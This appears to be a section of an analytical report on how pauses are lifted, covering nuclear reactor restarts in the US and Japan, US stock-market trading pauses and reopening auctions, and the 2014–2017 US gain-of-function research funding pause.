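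The Davis-Besse case looks a little like Cooper, but the NRC had much more than promises to rely on, because its staff had carried out well over a dozen special inspections. According to Grobe (2004), in *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, the panel also asked NRC staff whether they had any concerns about the restart as the checklist neared completion. It added their answers to a longer list of matters to resolve before restart. Grobe, who chaired the panel, sent its recommendation on 26 February 2004.

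The two senior officials at headquarters agreed on 5 March, and the regional administrator, James Caldwell, signed the approval on 8 March. The reactor had been shut for just over two years. Federal investigators were still looking into possible wrongdoing connected with the damage, but the NRC had reviewed their results and saw no need for immediate enforcement action.

When the NRC approved the restart, it also issued a legally binding order. The order required FirstEnergy to obtain independent assessments of its operations, engineering, fault correction and safety culture every year for five years, and to inspect important parts of the cooling system partway through the next operating cycle. This gave the NRC some power to enforce the commitments that FirstEnergy had not yet met.

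About a day after the restart, FirstEnergy had to shut the reactor down again because of faulty valves. *Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown* (Hauter, 2004), a statement for the advocacy group Public Citizen, called it troubling that nobody had found the faults earlier. That's a fair complaint after two years of inspections, but staff found two of the valves inoperable during startup, and some faults may be hard to detect in a plant that has been cold for two years. The NRC had planned to observe the startup continuously, which suggests that it did not regard its approval as proof that everything would work.

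### Japan after 2011

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima plant of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) in Japan, and about 160,000 people fled. A nationwide shutdown of reactors followed. To restart a reactor, its owner had to satisfy a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), that it met new safety standards. In practice the owner also needed the consent of local governments, above all the prefecture. Because the owner needs both approvals, a reactor that meets every technical standard can stay shut for years while local politicians decide.

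By June 2026, only 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the disaster had restarted (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*). The other 39 include the three that melted down, so the share of usable reactors that have restarted is somewhat higher than these numbers suggest.

The plant in Yamaguchi's title is Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in Niigata Prefecture. TEPCO, which also owns this plant, fitted it with filtered vents and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions. It restarted Unit 6 in early 2026, nearly 15 years after the Fukushima disaster.

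Niigata accepted the restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Units 6 and 7 after confirming seven points with the national government. The government reported progress on these points to the prefecture on 20 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026). Work had begun at 24 of about 50 planned shelters but was not complete at any of the 88 places on the evacuation roads. Unit 6 was already running by then. Like the NRC at Cooper, the prefecture had agreed to a restart on the basis of work that others still had to do, and it had presumably lost much of its bargaining power once the reactor was running.

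Unit 7 can't restart until TEPCO completes an anti-terrorism facility, a backup from which staff could control the reactor after an attack. TEPCO had planned to finish it in August 2029, according to NHK's *柏崎刈羽原発7号機 テロ対策施設 完成「延期」で調整 東京電力* (2026). On 26 November 2026, TEPCO disclosed that it was revising the schedule for building both units' facilities after finding uneven concrete in part of a main structure, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり* (2026). Unit 7 will be delayed by more than a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026), so a restart before late 2030 looks unlikely.

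Unit 6 can run while its own facility is unfinished because the NRA gives owners time to build one. Owners had five years from the approval of the construction plan. In August 2026 the NRA announced that it would count the five years from the start of operation instead, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. Under the old rule, the Onagawa 2 reactor, which had restarted without a finished facility, would have had to stop in December. The new starting date may be justified, but moving a deadline a few months before a running reactor is due to miss it is awkward for a regulator, and the next owner to fall behind will probably ask for the same change.

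### How far the decision moves

The evidence broadly indicates that the more an event undermines trust in the operator, the further the restart decision moves from the operator. When a reactor trips as it should, there is little reason to doubt the operator, who decides when to restart. At Davis-Besse, the company had missed a leak for so long that it corroded the reactor vessel. Senior NRC officials made the restart decision, and they also wanted to know whether they could rely on the company's paperwork. After Fukushima, restarts in practice required local consent as well as approval from a new national regulator.

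Distrust of the operator doesn't explain every case. A company with an excellent record still needs the NRC's authorisation if its reactor exceeds a safety limit, because that rule depends on a measurement. Japan's stoppage applied to every nuclear operator, including those whose reactors the earthquake hadn't damaged, so distrust of TEPCO alone can't explain it.

A regulator's distrust of a plant can also grow for years while the plant keeps running, and even a demanding restart criterion has no effect until a reactor is shut down. NRC managers first discussed Salem as a problem plant in January 1990, and both of its reactors were still in service in 1995.

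## How halted stocks and markets reopen

A US stock exchange can reopen trading after a sudden price move without knowing why the price moved, whereas a reactor's owner has to look for the cause of a trip before restarting. The exchange needs only a price at which buyers and sellers will trade, and its rules define this condition precisely enough for a computer to apply them.

### From price band to trading pause

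The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) plan sets the rules for individual stocks. US exchanges drew it up after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed within minutes and then recovered. The plan aims to prevent trades outside a moving price range. A central processor, which collects prices from all the exchanges, averages a stock's trade prices over the past five minutes and sets limits, called price bands, a fixed percentage below and above that average. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee, the percentage is 5% for companies in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes and for some heavily traded funds. It is 10% for most other stocks above $3, and higher for cheaper ones.

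Suppose a smaller company's stock has been trading at about $100, so its bands are $90 and $110. Heavy selling then pushes the lowest offer anywhere down to $90. Nobody may trade at a lower price, so the offer stays at $90 and the stock enters a "limit state". If buyers take all the shares on offer at $90 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. If not, the primary exchange, where the company's shares are listed, declares a five-minute pause, and every other trading venue must stop too.

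When the SEC (2019) made the plan permanent, it cited two analyses in which over 90% of limit states ended in less than five seconds.

The pause is for larger changes. If bad news has made the company worth only $80 a share, nobody will buy at $90. With no trades, the five-minute average can't fall, so the bands can't either, and the price would be stuck. A pause followed by an auction lets the price move to a new level in one step.

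### How a reopening auction finds a price

During the pause, traders can send and cancel orders, but no shares change hands. The primary exchange then holds an auction, matching the orders at the single price that lets the most shares trade. A limit order specifies the worst price its sender will accept. Someone who sends a market order specifies no price and accepts whatever price the auction sets.

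Say the $100 stock has paused at $90 and a few orders have arrived. Sellers have sent market orders for 400 shares. They have also offered 200 shares at $86 or more, 400 at $87 or more, 300 at $88 or more and 400 at $89 or more. Buyers want 200 shares at up to $89, 300 at up to $88, 400 at up to $87 and 500 at up to $86. Adding these up gives the totals at each price:

| Auction price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would supply | Shares that can trade |
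|---|---|---|---|
| $89 | 200 | 1,700 | 200 |
| $88 | 500 | 1,300 | 500 |
| $87 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| $86 | 1,400 | 600 | 600 |

The auction settles at $87, where 900 shares can trade. Everyone gets the same price, including the buyers who would have paid $89. One hundred shares on offer at $87 remain unsold and go into ordinary trading, where they are unlikely to do much harm because their owners won't accept less than $87. (Two prices sometimes tie. In the closing auction that follows a late pause, the exchange operator Cboe then uses the one nearer the last trade.)

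If the market orders to sell were for 4,000 shares instead of 400, at least 2,600 shares would go unsold at any price, because the buyers want only 1,400 between them. If the exchange reopened anyway, the unfilled sell orders would trade against each new buy order as it arrived and could quickly push the price into its next band.

The exchange therefore tries to attract the missing buyers by publishing the likely auction price and the size of the imbalance during the pause. NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange in the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) group, also accepts a special order that trades only if it reduces an imbalance. In the last five seconds before an auction, it rejects auction-only orders that would worsen the imbalance and doesn't process cancellations.

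### The repeated pauses of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 dropped about 5% within minutes of the US opening. Many stocks on the NYSE opened late. The delays were especially bad for exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of stocks but trade like single ones. Professional traders work out what to pay for a fund from the prices of the stocks in it. With many of those prices missing, they bid low or didn't bid, while other investors' sell orders kept arriving. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 traded at one point about 26% below its previous close.

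SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds that day, an average of almost three each. At the average rate for 2025, that many pauses would take about six weeks.

The main failure was that trading pauses repeated. Under the rules of the time, the primary exchange tried to hold an auction after five minutes. If it couldn't, it extended the pause by another five. Its auction collar, the price range within which the auction had to settle, did not widen for the second attempt. After ten minutes, other exchanges could resume trading without the primary one, in some situations with no price bands. A large block of unsold shares could therefore outlast the pause and trigger another.

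NYSE Arca said it proposed the reform to reduce repeat pauses in a single stock, including those that result from a large order imbalance. The SEC published the proposal as *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change Amending NYSE Arca Equities Rules*. By then, the exchange was using interim collars, which limited the auction price of a stock above $50 to only 3% either side of the last sale price. If a stock had last sold at $90, its auction could not have settled below $87.30.

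A separate flaw affected stocks that opened without a trade. The processor set their first reference price at the midpoint between the best buying and selling quotes, which could be far from any sensible price. The resulting price bands triggered pauses at the wrong levels. From July 2016, the processor used the previous day's closing price instead, and the number of pauses dropped significantly.

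### Two extensions under the Twelfth Amendment

The exchanges responded to the events of August 2015 mainly through the Twelfth Amendment to the LULD plan, which took effect on 20 November 2017 together with matching changes to the primary exchanges' own rules. Previously, a pause could lapse on other exchanges after ten minutes even if the primary exchange had failed to reopen the stock. Now the pause continues until the primary exchange reopens it.

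The auction can go ahead only if the price lies inside the collars and no market orders are left unfilled. Otherwise, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the collar in the direction of the buying or selling pressure.

The first lower collar is 5% below the band that triggered the pause. For the $100 stock, that band was $90, and 5% of $90 is $4.50, so the collar starts at $85.50. Each extension takes off another $4.50. The upper collar stays at the old upper band of $110. NYSE's *Enhancement to Reopening Process after LULD Trading Pause* (2017) uses the same bands to explain the rule to traders. With some invented auction prices, two extensions might go like this:

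| Time since the pause began | Collars | Price that would match the orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $85.50 to $110 | $80 | First extension |
| 10 minutes | $81.00 to $110 | $75 | Second extension |
| 12 minutes | $76.50 to $110 | $78 | Auction at $78 |

After five minutes, the matching price of $80 is below the collar, so the exchange extends the pause and lowers the collar, though not as far as $80. By ten minutes, more sellers have arrived and the matching price has dropped to $75. The exchange extends the pause again and lowers the collar to $76.50. The first extension always lasts its full five minutes, but during later ones the exchange reopens the stock as soon as both conditions hold. Two minutes into the second extension, new buyers raise the matching price to $78 and the auction runs at once. Trading resumes with new bands around $78, at $70.20 and $85.80.

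The collars are lopsided because prices that have dropped suddenly often bounce back. If buyers rushed in during the pause, the stock could reopen at $105 but not at $112, because traders could have paid only the lower price before the pause. If the pressure switched completely from selling to buying, the exchange would start widening the upper collar instead, to $114.50.

Widening the collar in steps is a compromise. A wide collar from the start might let an auction with few orders settle at an absurd price after five minutes, while a narrow one that never widened could keep a stock halted all day. In approving NYSE Arca's version, the SEC (2017) called the steps a "measured approach" that would give traders more time to offset an imbalance. The exchange argued that the exact size of each step therefore matters less, which seems right, although a bigger step still means a faster reopening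 at a potentially worse price.

There are two exceptions to waiting for the primary exchange. If that exchange has a technical failure, the SEC's *Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* lets other exchanges resume trading, but no sooner than ten minutes after the pause began. The processor calculates their price bands from the price at which the stock paused, and makes the bands three times as wide for the first 30 seconds. For the $100 stock, the wider bands would be $63 to $117.

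The other exception is at the end of the day. If a stock is still in a pause ten minutes before the close, the primary exchange attempts a closing auction instead of resuming ordinary trading. On NYSE Arca, this auction uses the collars from the last attempt to reopen, because the usual closing collars would be too narrow for a stock that is still paused.

The exchanges also barred traders from asking to cancel a reopening trade as an obvious error. They reasoned that a price reached gradually and in public is unlikely to be a mistake. A sale at $78 in the reopening therefore stands, even if the stock is back at $100 by lunch.

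By 2018 the exchanges could report that prices had been stable after reopenings, including during that February's volatile trading. But there had been no day like 24 August 2015 since, so the new rules were untested in the conditions that had exposed the flaws in the old ones.

### Market-wide halts and March 2020

Trading stops across the market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither can happen after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day, whatever the time.

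The market-wide halt ends after 15 minutes, but each stock must still complete its own auction before it trades again. On NYSE Arca, the auction collars start 5% below and 5% above the stock's last price, because a market-wide fall gives no reason to expect more pressure in one direction than the other. If a stock's auction fails, the stock stays halted for another five minutes, as it would after an ordinary pause.

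This rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The index fell 7% within six minutes of the opening on 9 and 12 March, and within about a second on 16 March. The fourth halt, on 18 March, began shortly before 1 p.m. Trading resumed after each halt, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. It closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on the four days.

A working group of exchanges and other market participants studied these halts and concluded in March 2021 that the rule had worked as intended, and that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute halt length. It also saw no need to prevent halts just after the opening, although many stocks had hardly begun to trade when the market halted on 16 March.

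### China's circuit breaker of January 2016

China introduced a similar rule at the start of 2016 and dropped it after four trading days. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

The index hit both thresholds on the first trading day, 4 January. On 7 January it had fallen 5% by 9:42 a.m. Trading resumed at 9:57, and by 9:59 the index was down more than 7% and the market had closed for the day, after about 14 minutes of trading.

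That evening, China's securities regulator suspended the circuit breaker. It denied that the rule was the main cause of the falls, but thought the harm outweighed the benefit because of a "magnet effect", in which investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts and so push the index towards the threshold. The effect is probably strongest just after a first halt, when investors know that a second would prevent them from selling until the next day, and in China the second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first.

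### Whether the halts changed prices

There is only weak evidence that halts calmed the market in New York or caused panic in Shanghai.

Chinese investors had other reasons to sell on 7 January. The central bank had just set a noticeably lower exchange rate for the yuan, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. On 11 January, with the circuit breaker gone, the CSI 300 still fell about 5%. The speed of the fall after 9:57 on 7 January fits the magnet effect, but it also fits a rapid decline that resumed after a 15-minute halt.

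The American outcome is also less different from the Chinese one than it looks. The S&P 500 closed 2.5 percentage points below the level that had triggered the halt on 12 March 2020, and five points below it on 16 March. If the second US threshold had been two points below the first and had closed the market, as in China, trading would have ended early on at least those two days. Much of the contrast may therefore come from the spacing of the thresholds rather than from how investors used the 15-minute halt.

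The working group's finding that the halts calmed the market has a similar weakness. A halt happens only after an extreme fall, and extreme falls often slow down or partly reverse on their own, so we can't tell whether the market would have calmed on 9 March without the halt. The exchanges were also judging a rule they operated, though that doesn't make them wrong.

Single-stock pauses offer better evidence, because there are thousands of them and the rules have changed several times. The SEC relied on studies that compared the LULD plan with an earlier system, which paused stocks after large moves but had no price bands. SEC economists found that the newer plan reduced short-lived volatility, though the result depended on the method they used. But another analysis found more pauses and more cancelled trades among smaller companies' stocks under the newer plan. The SEC thought the faulty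 morning reference prices might explain this, since the data came from before exchanges fixed them. These studies mostly test the bands, pauses and auctions together, so they provide little evidence about the restart rule alone.

### Halts for pending news

When a stock is halted for pending news, at least the company knows the reason from the start. Trading can restart once the company has disclosed the news and traders have had enough time to read it and send orders. Nasdaq can also halt a stock while it waits for the company to answer questions. This kind of halt has no time limit, so a company that doesn't answer can leave its shareholders unable to sell.

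Until recently, Nasdaq reopened stocks after news halts without price collars on the auction. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of a Proposed Rule Change to Amend Equity 4* (2025) added them. The rule covers several kinds of halt, but news halts made up 98% of those it would have applied to in 2023.

Traders get five minutes to enter orders before the exchange first tries to hold an auction. For a stock that last traded at $100, the collars, which limit the reopening price, start at $90 and $110. If orders would match at $122, say because a drug trial has succeeded, the exchange waits another five minutes and widens the collars to $80 and $120. The price is still outside them, so the exchange widens them by a further 20%, to $60 and $140. The stock can then reopen as soon as the orders balance.

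These collars are wider than those for volatility pauses, and they widen on both sides at once. Nasdaq reasons that news is more likely to justify a large price change, and that nobody knows beforehand which way the price will go. A 22% jump after a successful trial is plausible, and the exchange has no reason to delay it for long. The same jump in a stock with no news would deserve more suspicion. The two sets of collars therefore partly reflect the cause of the halt, even though neither rule requires anyone to check whether the new price makes sense.

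### Data failures and overnight trading

Exchanges have also been rewriting their rules for failures of the central processor, without which traders can't see reliable prices across the market. In August 2025, NYSE National adopted a separate category of halt for processor outages and serious delays, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE National Fine-Tunes Trading Pauses* (2025). During normal trading hours, the exchange won't resume trading in a stock covered by the LULD plan until it receives the first price band for that stock.

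The band is a useful restart criterion because the processor must be at least partly working to send it, but its arrival does not show that the fault is permanently fixed. If a failure has stopped many stocks, the exchanges can restart them in stages, which gives trading firms time to reconnect. Some of these rules were still pending in 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *NYSE American Refreshes Trading Halt Lists for Clarity* (2026), when NYSE American filed its version in March, it planned to wait and introduce the rules at the same time as other exchanges.

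The other large change is overnight trading. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca are due to start overnight sessions on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026). The LULD bands previously applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., but the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) adds a simpler version from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m.

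The overnight price bands stay fixed. For most stocks, the primary exchange compares the official closing price with the last price at 7:45 p.m. and sets the lower band 20% below the lower price and the upper band 20% above the higher one. A stock that closed at $100 and had a last price of $106 at 7:45 p.m. would have bands of $80 and $127.20.

A stock that reaches one of these bands isn't paused automatically, but the primary exchange can halt it at its discretion, for instance if traders keep sending orders outside the bands. If the exchange does so, the stock can't reopen until the overnight session has ended. The SEC's reason is that there will probably be more buyers and sellers by then.

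That seems sensible, since an auction can't find a good price without orders. Writing for MEMX, a US exchange, Griffiths (2025) examined trading on existing overnight venues in *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading*. Among stocks that traded on a given night, the median volume was 288 shares. Griffiths also doubted that pauses would help while the bands stayed fixed, because a stock could resume trading with the same bands as before. For the few stocks that trade heavily at night, he suggested bands that move, as they do in the daytime, and thought pauses might then be useful.

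The exchanges describe the overnight rules as a first phase and plan to propose permanent rules after studying the sessions. NYSE Arca has also proposed a halt for stocks facing a major corporate action, such as a share split. Trading would stop before 9 p.m. the previous evening and resume by auction at 8 a.m., according to FindKnowDo's *NYSE Arca Proposes Trading-Halt Rule Change for Corporate Actions*. Firms have used the long overnight break to prepare for these events, but it is about to shrink to an hour.

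### Reopening without knowing the cause

A volatility pause or a market-wide halt can end before anyone has explained the price move. The best argument for this is that explanations take too long. US regulators took almost five months to publish their main report on the flash crash, which lasted less than an hour. If exchanges had to wait for an explanation like that before reopening, investors who needed cash could not sell, and funds could not price what they held.

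Often there is also no single cause to find. A stock may fall 10% because many people have separately decided that it is worth less. If an explanation were required before trading resumed, an official would have to decide whether those people were right. Giving an official the power to keep a stock halted until its price looked reasonable would probably do more damage than the occasional bad auction.

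Reopening a stock too soon also does fairly little harm. Price bands apply again as soon as it reopens, so if the trouble continues, the usual result is another pause. For the same reason, a reactor can restart after an unexplained trip if its protection system worked.

In August 2015, by contrast, five-minute pauses did not help professional traders value exchange-traded funds, because too many stock prices were still missing. Many funds reopened under the same conditions and promptly paused again. A faulty trading program raises a similar problem, since it may keep sending bad orders after every pause until its owner notices.

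The widening collars make the auction more likely to succeed eventually, whatever caused the imbalance, so they don't solve this. For the $100 stock, an hour of extensions would bring the lower collar down to $31.50. If a software error caused the selling, investors who sold at such a price would take a real loss and could no longer ask the exchange to cancel the trade as an obvious error. Long delays give people a chance to notice the error and send buy orders. That is probably enough for a well-known company, but it may not be for a small one that few people watch.

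An exchange can also impose a halt at its discretion when something looks badly wrong, but this works only if somebody notices in time. With dozens of pauses on an average day, staff can't investigate each one in five minutes.

Investigation of causes mostly happens after trading resumes, and it usually leads to a change in the rules for everyone. As a condition of making the LULD plan permanent, the exchanges agreed to publish quarterly and annual reports, and the SEC can demand a further report after any major market event. This approach is slow. Almost 27 months passed between the repeated pauses of August 2015 and the new auction rules, and in the meantime stocks kept pausing and reopening under the old ones.

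## The condition that ended the 2014–2017 gain-of-function funding pause

The US government's 2014 pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted until the government had consulted widely and adopted a new policy, as it had promised to do. It had no test for ending the pause that a computer could check, like the one for reopening a halted US stock.

### What the government paused

The pause began on 17 October 2014 and covered influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The government chose them because they can spread by the respiratory route and so might cause a pandemic. SARS spread to 29 countries after its discovery in 2003 and killed about 10% of known patients, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). MERS, first reported in Saudi Arabia in 2012, has killed about 35%.

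The pause covered any experiment that researchers could reasonably expect to make a virus more harmful in mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. In November the U.S. Government explained that the rule applied to every flu virus, not only the most dangerous strains. Scientists could still get funding for computer modelling and for work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus.

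The immediate reason for the pause was a run of accidents at federal laboratories. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed. In July, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. None of that year's accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, according to the *Meeting Summary* (2016) of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government. But the accidents made it harder to believe that a laboratory would never let an enhanced virus escape. The worry about enhanced viruses dated back to the bird flu experiments that had led to the researchers' own moratorium in 2012.

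The trigger was therefore only loosely linked to the halted work. If careless handling had been the whole problem, the government could have kept the pause until laboratories corrected their procedures, but it set no such condition.

The pause was also only partly mandatory. Researchers under government contracts had to stop, but those with existing grants were only asked to. NIH would not renew their funding for the paused work, though it still accepted applications for such research and offered to help researchers switch to experiments outside the pause. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many scientists and left them unsure how to proceed. Some stopped more work than they had to. In May 2016 Ryan Ritterson, an analyst who had worked with the board's contractor, told the board that many researchers had stopped because they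 feared the pause might cover their work.

### A process and a policy

The U.S. Government said the pause would last until "a robust and broad deliberative process is completed" that results in a new policy on gain-of-function research. The government would then declare the pause over.

Neither half of the condition restricted what the policy could contain, so a policy that allowed all of the paused experiments would have met it, as would one that banned them all. The government set no acceptable level for the chance of a virus escaping or for expected deaths, and it did not require laboratories to become safer than they had been in October 2014. The process had to include weighing the risks of the research against its benefits and comparing it with safer approaches, but the comparison didn't have to produce a particular result.

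This was formally release by condition but in practice close to release by permission, because the government that had imposed the pause also wrote the policy that would end it. Without that policy, the pause would continue.

Some scientists had wanted a more demanding condition. *Dual Use and Gain-of-Function Research Oversight Policy* (Wolinetz, 2020) quotes a statement by the Cambridge Working Group, which wanted such experiments curtailed until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of their risks and benefits. This condition set no maximum risk either, but it would have let critics argue that an assessment wasn't credible. A rival group, Scientists for Science, preferred to rely on well-run laboratories rather than limit the kinds of experiment people could do.

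The government planned to spend six months on advice and three on writing the policy. Each stage took about 19 months.

### Gryphon's estimate of the risks

The board's first task was to advise on how to study the risks and benefits. It approved a framework for the study on 5 May 2015, according to NSABB (2015). Under the original timetable, it should have delivered its final recommendations by then.

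Gryphon Scientific, an independent contractor, spent eight months on the study and produced about a thousand pages. Casagrande (2016), who had led the project, summarised the results for the board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*.

Gryphon calculated the risk of an accident by multiplying three quantities: the probability of an infection outside the laboratory's containment, the probability that the resulting outbreak escapes local control, and the harm a global outbreak would do. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory causes one such infection per thousand years of work, one in ten of these infections escapes local control, and the resulting pandemic would kill ten million people. The expected toll is then 1,000 deaths per year of work.

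Because the numbers are multiplied, the same change can matter a great deal in one virus and hardly at all in another. Natural bird flu viruses spread so poorly between people that the second number is close to zero, so making the virus deadlier adds almost no risk. Making it more transmissible raises that second number, and Gryphon found that this was the only change that significantly raised the risk from bird flu. Greater transmissibility could also raise the risk from coronaviruses, though the increase would have to be modest for SARS and large for MERS. But researchers had no animal model for studying coronavirus transmission, so they couldn't yet make this change deliberately.

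Gryphon's most useful result for setting a threshold was that a modified flu virus would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any known natural strain if it spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it made ill. Every other combination of traits came out below the natural 1918 flu virus in total risk.

The study also compared how often work with each virus would cause an infection, with seasonal flu set at 1. Laboratory biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

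| Virus | Biosafety level | Relative chance of a laboratory infection |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | 2 | 1 |
| Bird flu | 3 | 0.43 |
| Pandemic flu | 3 | 0.10 |
| SARS | 3 | 0.03 |
| MERS | 3 | 0.01 |

The bird flu figure mostly reflects infections of wild birds rather than people. The differences in the table also reflect the laboratories as much as the viruses, because workers at level 3 have extra respiratory protection.

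Deliberate release mattered about as much as accidents. A thief who secretly infected a member of the public would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected laboratory worker, because laboratories monitor staff health and can isolate infected staff. Gryphon estimated that one such act every 50 to 200 years would match the risk from accidents.

In assessing the benefits, Gryphon judged some coronavirus work essential. Researchers need animals that develop the human disease to test drugs and vaccines, and producing the disease in animals can require adapting the virus to a new host or making it more virulent. For other purposes, safer methods could also help.

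None of this established how much risk the board should accept. Gryphon had measured the change in risk relative to natural strains, so a reader who already thought those strains too dangerous to handle would learn little from its results. Casagrande also warned that nobody could convert greater spread among caged ferrets into a rate of spread among people in a city. This is a good argument against a numerical end condition, because if the government had said in 2014 that research could resume below a certain risk, it would have had no reliable way to tell which experiments qualified.

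Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose bird flu experiments had helped start the dispute, had expected this. He told NPR (2014) that whatever the numbers were, "in the end it will still be a judgment call by someone, somewhere."

Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, complained of having less than a month to comment before the board's January meeting, and so looked only at the chapter on accidents. The consultation was otherwise broad, and Wolinetz counts eight public meetings, about 100 invited speakers and panellists, and about 50 public commenters.

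### From the board's advice to a policy

The board also had an ethical analysis by Michael Selgelid of Monash University, who treated an experiment's acceptability as a matter of degree rather than looking for a single threshold. On 24 May 2016, the board voted unanimously to adopt its recommendations with a few small edits, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*.

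In 2016, a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity mainly recommended that a small subset of gain-of-function research get an extra review before the government funded it. The subset covered experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to produce a pathogen both likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death.

The pause had covered three kinds of virus and applied if an experiment enhanced either trait, whereas the new definition covered any pathogen but required both traits in the result. A project that made a flu virus slightly more harmful could therefore fall under the pause but not the new review. The change roughly fits Gryphon's finding that the combination of traits mattered most, although the board used the words "likely highly" where Gryphon had used a 5% death rate. But Casagrande, speaking as a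 member of the public, told the May meeting that the draft did not match his study's findings on viruses that evade immunity.

The board accepted that some studies should never go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks. It offered eight principles for judging proposals one at a time, but declined to list the studies it would rule out. A list would have given researchers more certainty, though it could have gone out of date or missed an experiment nobody had thought of.

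The recommendations were advisory. On 9 January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the White House issued guidance for government departments based on them. Under this guidance, a department that adopted a suitable review mechanism would meet the requirements for lifting the moratorium on its own funding. This made the vague condition of 2014 much more specific and allowed each department to meet it separately.

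The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, issued a six-page framework eleven months later, on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) described the framework as a condition for lifting the ban.

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that no department other than HHS created such a review. On a strict reading, the others never met the condition. That may not have mattered much in practice, since HHS is also the only department that has reported funding research of this kind.

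### The eight criteria

Under the framework, NIH or another HHS agency first decides whether a proposal is likely to involve an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", which HHS defined much as the board had. If so, the agency refers the proposal to a review group drawn from across the department. The group applies eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
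2. Reviewers can reasonably judge the pathogen to be a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential risks are justified when compared with the potential benefits to society.
4. No feasible, equally effective method would answer the same question with less risk.
5. The researchers and their institution have shown that they can work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
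6. The researchers can be expected to communicate their results responsibly.
7. The funding arrangements allow the government and the institution to manage risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion seems to make a more dangerous pathogen more likely to pass, presumably because studying a threat is worth some risk only if people might face it. The board's version was stricter and required scientific evidence that the pathogen could arise naturally.

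HHS also loosened other wording. The board had wanted research with a high impact on its field, but HHS asked only that it be sound. HHS also expected researchers to communicate their results responsibly rather than share them broadly, as the board had expected, which allows them to withhold details that could help someone misuse the results.

None of the criteria contains a number. The fifth is probably the easiest to check, because reviewers can  look at an institution's past record of following safety and security procedures, as HHS officials told GAO they do. The third requires much the same judgment that scientists had been disputing since before the pause.

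The group's recommendation is advisory. The funding agency makes the final decision and can require safety measures as a condition of the grant. It must report its decision to the review group and the White House.

### How individual projects restarted

NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and wrote to their lead scientists, asking them to check. The final count was 21. Ten of these received exemptions while the pause was still in force, NIH's director, Francis Collins, told reporters (Scientific American, *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). Five of the exempted projects concerned flu and five concerned MERS (TheBlaze, 2017).

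A scientist who wanted an exemption first contacted the official in charge of the grant or contract. Agency staff considered whether the pause covered the experiment and, if so, whether the work might be "urgently necessary", the standard for an exemption. If they thought so, the agency's head made the final decision in writing. The process could be quick. By 18 December 2014, two months into the pause, NIH had exempted all five studies that used mice to model MERS, along with two flu studies.

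Nearly half the projects passed the "urgently necessary" test, which sounds strict. Either NIH applied it generously or the pause had covered much work that few people were worried about. Gryphon's later figures give some support to the second explanation, at least for MERS, which had the lowest chance of a laboratory infection of any virus in the study.

The other 11 projects did not restart automatically when the pause ended. On the day NIH lifted it, officials had not yet decided what would happen to a handful of flu and MERS studies still on hold, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. Any that met the new definition had to go through the new review.

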